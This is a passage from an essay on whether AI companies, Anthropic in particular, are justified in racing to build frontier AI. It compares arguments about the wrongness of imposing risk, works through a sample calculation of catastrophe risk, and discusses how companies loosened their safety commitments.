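Pace's first two comparisons also assume that someone can stop the worse group, which Alexander denies. In them, the reader is a government that has already stopped that group and must decide whether to reward or punish the other. Such a government should of course stop both, but Alexander asks what to do when nobody can stop the worse group. The doomsday device comparison is closer to Alexander's question because it concerns what an employee should do. Even there, the answer may depend on whether the employer's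 device would be less likely to go off, and Pace describes that difference only as being "slightly smarter about safety".

### Wrongness and harm

Someone can believe that a company lowers the risk by racing and still think it has no right to race. Companies that build dangerous AI, even careful ones, impose a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Mowshowitz calls building something that might kill everyone "rather deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself whatever the results, although he isn't a deontologist. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Alexander could reply that people who never agreed to the risk would still prefer the smaller one. The disagreement is about whether lowering a risk gives someone permission to impose it, and better forecasts can't settle that.

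The question of effects does depend on forecasts. Return to the company whose decision changes the chance of a dangerous race from 95% to 80%. Suppose that such a race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe with the company in it and 35% without it, because the remaining companies are less careful, and that there is no risk if the race ends. The total risk is

0.95 × 30% = 28.5% if it races

0.80 × 35% = 28% if it stops

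Stopping is very slightly better. If the company's absence raised the risk of the race to 40%, the total after stopping would be 32%, and racing would be better. So even people who agree that Anthropic is the most careful company need to know how much its decisions affect others.

Anthropic's account suggests that a company's conduct does affect other companies. Anthropic says its first scaling policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks. A company that claims this influence can't also treat its rivals' conduct as fixed. But the rivals gave up little by copying the policy, far less than they would by pausing.

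Influence can also work in the other direction. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the February change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which then gives companies a reason to loosen them further. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a retreat across the industry. The critics had predicted this, but competition could have caused the retreat without Anthropic's change.

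Anthropic's new reporting rules require the company to compare its safeguards with its rivals' when it uses those rivals to justify going ahead. The most important gap remains, because the rules don't require Anthropic to estimate what the rivals would do if it stopped. In the example, that estimate is the 80% figure, and raising it to 85% is enough to make racing the better choice.
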